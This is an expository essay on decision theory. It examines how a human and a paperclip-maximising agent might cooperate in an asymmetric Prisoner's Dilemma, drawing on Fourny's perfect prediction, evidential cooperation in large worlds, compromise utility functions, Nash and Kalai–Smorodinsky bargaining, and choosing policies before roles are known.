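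*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) defines a *linking* as a restriction on the pairs of decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will decide alike". A linking is *self-confirming* if both agents' believing it leads them to make it true. In one example, two agents with a common cause must each decide whether to buy a coupon, and each may or may not value it at an extra 5 pence. At most prices, the belief that they will decide alike is self-confirming. But there is a 5-pence range in which an agent who held that belief would buy only if it placed the extra value on the coupon. If just one of them did, the belief would lead them to decide differently. Without the belief, neither would buy in that range, so they would decide alike.

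The skewed game has a similar range, between 3/4 and 10/11. Both players cooperate if they both put the match probability above 10/11, and both defect if they both put it below 3/4. The range is narrower when the payoffs are more alike. With a temptation of 3.1 instead of 10, the maximiser's threshold would be about 0.756, so the players would disagree only at match probabilities between 0.75 and 0.756.

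If both players were certain that their choices would match and could choose only between C and D, both would cooperate despite the skew. But that certainty is harder to justify here, because the earlier proof that their choices must correspond assumed that their inputs differed only in names and scales. Here the relative spacing of the payoffs also differs, so a shared procedure can return different answers unless it uses only the order of the outcomes.

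### More than one way to cooperate

The players may also disagree about which outcome to aim for. Suppose the human cooperates and the maximiser cooperates with probability 0.75. The human's expected payoff is then 1.5 and the maximiser's is 4. Both do better than if both defected, but only the maximiser prefers this to mutual cooperation.

Mutual cooperation isn't even efficient if both players can see the result of a lottery. Suppose that with probability 2/3 the human defects while the maximiser cooperates, and otherwise they do the reverse. Compared with mutual cooperation, the human's expected payoff stays at 2 and the maximiser's rises from 2 to 3.33. They can also improve on mutual cooperation without a shared lottery.

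| Plan | Human expects | Maximiser expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Human cooperates; maximiser cooperates with probability 3/4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Human cooperates with probability 5/7, maximiser with probability 6/7, independently | 2 | 2.29 |
| Shared lottery: human alone defects with probability 2/3, otherwise maximiser alone defects | 2 | 3.33 |

With a shared lottery, exactly one player defects in every efficient plan, and the plans differ only in how often that player is the human. These plans form the *Pareto frontier*. Among those that leave both players better off than mutual defection, the human's payoff rises from 1 to 2.7 as the maximiser's falls from 6.67 to 1.

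A reader raised this difficulty in the 2011 LessWrong exchange about agents following timeless decision theory (TDT). He accepted that TDT agents would cooperate if everything were symmetric, but regarded this as ordinary superrationality. If the agents weren't exactly symmetric, he argued, neither could assume the other would do the same, and some might hold out for a different point on the frontier. Armstrong likewise argues that agents who aren't identical can disagree about who should get most of the gains, which turns the decision into a negotiation. He regards his own theory as incomplete without an agreed way to divide the gains.

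Being willing to accept any deal that beats mutual defection doesn't solve this. Suppose two programs read each other's code and each names a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets what its program named. Otherwise, both get nothing. A program that always makes the best reply to a fixed demand might share the money equally with a copy of itself. But its opponent would do better by switching to a program that always demands 9, because the first program would then demand only 1.

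### Superrationality without symmetry

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends Hofstadter's reasoning to asymmetric games. Fourny assumes that players are rational and correctly predict each other, and that both would still have been true if either player had acted differently. His method repeatedly eliminates outcomes that a player would not knowingly accept.

In the skewed game, each player can guarantee at least 1 by defecting. Neither would knowingly accept 0, which rules out the two outcomes where only one player defects. A player who cooperates can then count on 2, so neither would knowingly accept 1. This rules out mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation.

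The argument does not rely on a match between the players, and because Fourny uses only the ranking of payoffs, the size of the maximiser's temptation makes no difference. A causal theorist will reject the second round because it relies on the assumption that if the human had cooperated instead of defecting, the maximiser would have predicted this and cooperated too.

Fourny proves that at most one outcome can survive, provided that no player is indifferent between two outcomes and nobody randomises. If an outcome survives, it is also Pareto optimal among the outcomes in the table. In some games, no outcome survives. Fourny tried 12 million games with three actions for each player, and an outcome survived in about 9 million of them.

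The method selects a single plan, but which one depends on the actions in the table, so this doesn't fully answer the objection that there are several fair divisions. Suppose the maximiser gets a third option, a device that cooperates for it with probability 0.75. If we rank outcomes by expected payoff, the method now selects the plan in which the human cooperates and the maximiser uses the device, which gives the human 1.5 and the maximiser 4. If only the human has such a device, the method selects the plan in which she uses it and the maximiser cooperates, which gives her 2.25 and the maximiser 1.5. In both cases, the player with the extra option gets the better deal.

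Fourny's method gives a definite answer when the rules limit the players to two actions. If they can randomise, they first need to agree on a list of options, and their disagreement about how to divide the gains can reappear as a disagreement about the list.

### A shared compromise

The problem of dividing the gains would arise constantly in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), because distant civilisations would rarely have the same circumstances and opportunities.

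Oesterheld begins with an easy case, in which a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering has already eliminated most of the suffering it can reach. It can either reduce suffering slightly further, for a gain of 1 by its own standard, or create a happy society full of art and science, for a gain of 100 by the standards of agents elsewhere. Another civilisation cares about art and interesting things and has plenty of both, but its world contains a great deal of suffering that it could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

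When players have unequal opportunities to help each other, it is less clear what one player's choice indicates about the others' choices. Oesterheld imagines three players who own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake, have different tastes, and can send each other pieces but can't communicate. Even if they know that their decision procedures are identical, they can't infer from that alone whether a player who sends strawberry should expect vanilla in return, or how much.

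He proposes that all the players adopt the same *compromise utility function* and that each do its part in whatever plan that function ranks highest. His only requirement is that the function rank one prospect at least as high as another whenever every player does. John Harsanyi proved that such a function must be a weighted sum of the players' own utilities. The weights should be impartial, because players who favour their own values will miss trades in which another player would gain only slightly more than they lose.

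For the human and the maximiser, the compromise function is

u_H + λu_M,

where u_H is the human's utility, u_M is the maximiser's, and λ is the weight on the maximiser's. In the symmetric game, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for both, any λ between 1/2 and 2 makes mutual cooperation the best outcome, so the players don't need to agree on an exact weight.

In the skewed game, no weight λ makes mutual cooperation score highest. Mutual cooperation scores 2 + 2λ, which beats the 3 scored when only the human defects only if λ is above 1/2, and beats the 10λ scored when only the maximiser defects only if λ is below 1/4. The compromise function therefore ranks one of the lopsided outcomes highest. If λ is below 0.3, the human defects and the maximiser gets nothing. If λ is above 0.3, the maximiser defects and the human gets nothing. In both cases, the player who cooperates would have done better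 under mutual defection.

At exactly 0.3, the two lopsided outcomes tie, as does every lottery between them. The function permits a fair lottery but doesn't specify which one, and without a shared lottery the players can't tell whose turn it is to defect. Oesterheld describes a similar difficulty in a variant of a puzzle of Hofstadter's. Twenty people may each send a telegram, and if exactly five do, those five get a billion dollars each. The total is highest when five people send telegrams, but this doesn't determine which five should. The best they can do is for each to send one with probability 1/4, which succeeds only about 20% of the time.

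The players also need a way to choose the weights. One common method puts each player's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them up. In the skewed game, this amounts to setting λ at 0.3, so it produces the tie. Oesterheld objects more generally that the method can leave someone worse off than no compromise would. If a millionaire and a beggar give each other's preferences equal weight, the millionaire spends half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return. Oesterheld prefers weights that give every player the same expected gain.

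Equal gains would at least leave both players better off, but "equal" depends on the units. With the skewed game's original payoffs, an equal division gives each player 2.31. If we first rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, an equal division gives the human 1.85 and the maximiser 3.83 in the original units. Oesterheld accepts that his criterion compares different players' utilities, but he thinks a mistake in that comparison does less harm than it would in an unadjusted sum, because everyone still gains something.

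### Bargaining without talking

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, agrees that players must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach an efficient outcome, but argues against choosing the weights by rescaling everyone's utilities. He would first use bargaining theory to choose a division of the gains, then derive the weights from it.

The players can't bargain, so Treutlein suggests that a solution based on plausible axioms could serve as a *Schelling point*, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious too. His main candidate is the Nash bargaining solution. It picks the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the *disagreement point*, which is what they get if they reach no compromise.

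If the disagreement point in the skewed game is mutual defection, the solution maximises

(h − 1)(m − 1),

where h and m are the human's and the maximiser's expected payoffs. With a shared lottery, this gives the human 1.85 and the maximiser 3.83. The result doesn't depend on the units. If we multiply all the maximiser's utilities by 1,000, every product becomes 1,000 times larger and the same plan comes out on top. So the human and the maximiser can use it without comparing lives with paperclips.

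Treutlein calls the choice of disagreement point an open problem. One candidate is what the players would do in a Nash equilibrium. Another is what they would do if each chose its fallback action to strengthen its bargaining position. This second choice can lead to a compromise worse than a Nash equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the two are the same, because defecting is both a player's best reply and the action that most harms the other player.

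Treutlein also considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, whose axioms are plausible too. It gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain. In the skewed game, it selects the same division as the Nash solution. But if we lower the maximiser's temptation from 10 to 4, the Nash solution selects mutual cooperation, at 2 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the human 1.86 and the maximiser 2.14.

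That milder game also shows that a moderate skew does much less damage. Mutual cooperation remains the Nash solution until the maximiser's temptation exceeds 4, and efficient until the temptation exceeds 6. Oesterheld similarly suggests treating symmetry as a matter of degree. If one player gains only slightly more than the other from cooperating, the right choice may still be obvious to both.

Treutlein uses Spohn's dependency equilibria, in which a player's expectations about the others change with her own action, to check whether a compromise is stable. He extends Spohn's result to players who are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances, and shows that any plan everyone prefers to a Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution therefore qualifies, but so do mutual cooperation and the plan that gives the human 1.5 and the maximiser 4, so the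 players can't choose a division by stability alone.

Finnveden takes a different approach in *Asymmetric ECL*, building on his point that players' general policies correspond more clearly than their particular actions. He suggests that all the players follow the same abstract procedure. Each looks for a joint plan that divides the gains fairly and under which everyone expects to do better than they would by pursuing only their own values. A player who follows this procedure has evidence that others will follow it too, even if the players end up taking quite different actions.

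In Finnveden's example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount he likes. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the procedure has Bob send t dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5t − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − t, so both expect to gain if t is between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden thinks the most natural choice may be $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents. The Nash bargaining solution would be $2.25.

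He also works out when any such deal exists. Let c_A be the amount by which Alice thinks following the procedure raises the probability that Bob does, and c_B the corresponding amount for Bob. Let b_A be the benefit Alice can give Bob for each unit of cost to herself, and b_B the benefit Bob can give Alice. If at least one of them can adjust how much help they give, a mutually beneficial deal exists when

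c_A × c_B × b_A × b_B > 1.

For Alice and Bob, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1, or 1.25. Changing the units in which either player counts gains and losses doesn't affect the result, so the condition works for lives and paperclips. But the condition assumes that a given amount of help is always worth the same to the recipient. This isn't true in the skewed game, where the human's cooperation is worth 9 to the maximiser if the maximiser defects, but only 2 if it cooperates.

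The condition also explains why ECL needs a large universe. Suppose Alice is a paperclip maximiser who can make a staple for $1 or a paperclip for $6, while Bob is a staple maximiser who pays $6 for either. Each thinks its own cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates by only 10 percentage points. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, so no deal is possible.

Suppose the universe contains huge numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob, and each agent's cooperation makes others with the same values 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate. What Alice makes in her own factory then hardly matters. If she makes staples, the main downside for her is that other paperclip maximisers become more likely to do the same, and the main upside is that staple maximisers become more likely to make paperclips. Finnveden therefore divides the left side by 0.2 × 0.2, which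 gives 1.5, so a deal becomes possible. A weak link to agents with other values is enough for a deal if the link to agents with the same values is also weak.

With more than two parties, a fair division can also fail because some of them would do better by making a separate deal. In another of Finnveden's examples, two agents can each press a button that gives the other $3 but costs the presser and a third agent $1 each. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third agent loses $2. The third agent can press a button that costs it $1 and gives the others $1 each. If all three press, the group gains $3 in total, so the first two can't keep their $2 each without leaving the third with a loss. They would rather cooperate without the third agent, which would rather nobody cooperated. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution can break down for the same reason. This can't happen when humanity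 and the maximiser are the only players.

Neither Treutlein nor Finnveden shows that all reasonable players would choose the same division, but players who disagree about fairness can still keep some of the gains. Suppose the human and the maximiser both see the same random number between 0 and 1. The human follows the equal division of the original payoffs, under which she defects alone if the number is below 0.77 and the maximiser defects alone otherwise. The maximiser follows the Nash solution, which puts the cut-off at 0.62. If the number falls between the two cut-offs, both defect. The human's expected payoff is still about 2.0 and the maximiser's about 2.5, well above the 1 each would get from mutual defection.

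This works only if each player's restraint is evidence of the other's. If the human treats the maximiser's cut-off as fixed, she does better by raising her own, because she then gets 1 instead of 0 whenever the maximiser defects. The maximiser has the same reason to lower its cut-off, and if both reason this way, they defect every time. To avoid this, they need a link between how much each claims, even if they don't claim exactly the same share.

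### Choosing before the roles are known

Players could restore the symmetry by choosing a policy before they know which position they will occupy. In one version, which Harsanyi used in his work on social welfare, a person chooses without knowing who she will be. If she is equally likely to be the human or the maximiser, she should maximise the average of their utilities. But this brings back the problem of units. With the skewed game's original numbers, the average is highest when the human cooperates and the maximiser defects, which leaves the human with nothing. If both players' utilities are put on a scale from 0 to 1, the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates have the same average.

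In another version, the players keep their own values and are uncertain only about their circumstances. In Oesterheld's example, two agents share a cake machine, and one likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla while the other has the opposite taste. Each agent will press one of two buttons, either to get some cake for itself or to give the other agent 20% more than that amount. They don't yet know which flavour the machine makes.

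Counting a unit of the less-liked flavour as 1 unit of utility, each agent can expect 1.5 if both send themselves one unit of cake, 1.8 if both always send cake to the other, and 2.2 if both send everything to whichever agent prefers the flavour. Before they know the flavour, their positions are symmetric, and both prefer the last policy. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover would do better to keep her own cake. Oesterheld argues that she should have committed herself to that policy in advance, as an agent following UDT in effect does.

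The same approach works for the skewed game if a fair coin decides which player has the temptation of 10. If the players' policy is that whoever has the larger temptation defects and the other cooperates, each expects 5 before the toss, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. Each player compares only its own payoffs in the two roles, so neither has to compare lives with paperclips. The coin toss also determines how to divide the gains, because both players have the same prospects beforehand and no other policy gives them a higher equal payoff.

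Nobody tossed a coin before humanity met the maximiser, so one LessWrong contributor tried to do without one by imagining two games in progress at once. In one, billions of human lives are at stake against a few paperclips. In the other, a few cents are at stake against hundreds of paperclips. Both sides would gain if each gave way in the game that mattered less to it, because humans would gladly lose the cents to save the lives, and the maximiser would gladly give up a few paperclips to get hundreds. A critic replied that the mere possibility of a reversed game gives a player who knows about only one game no reason to sacrifice anything. A defender asked why anyone should assume that the games they didn't know about favoured them.

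The answer depends on how likely each role was beforehand. The human should prefer the policy of yielding to the larger temptation over mutual cooperation only if she had more than a 1/5 chance of having that temptation herself. If her chance was 1/10, the policy was worth 1 to her, the same as mutual defection. When a real and known random process assigns the roles, the players can agree on these probabilities. Otherwise they have to imagine a process, and they already know which player each choice would favour. The maximiser would benefit from imagining a fair coin, while the human would do better to insist that the maximiser was certain to get the larger temptation.
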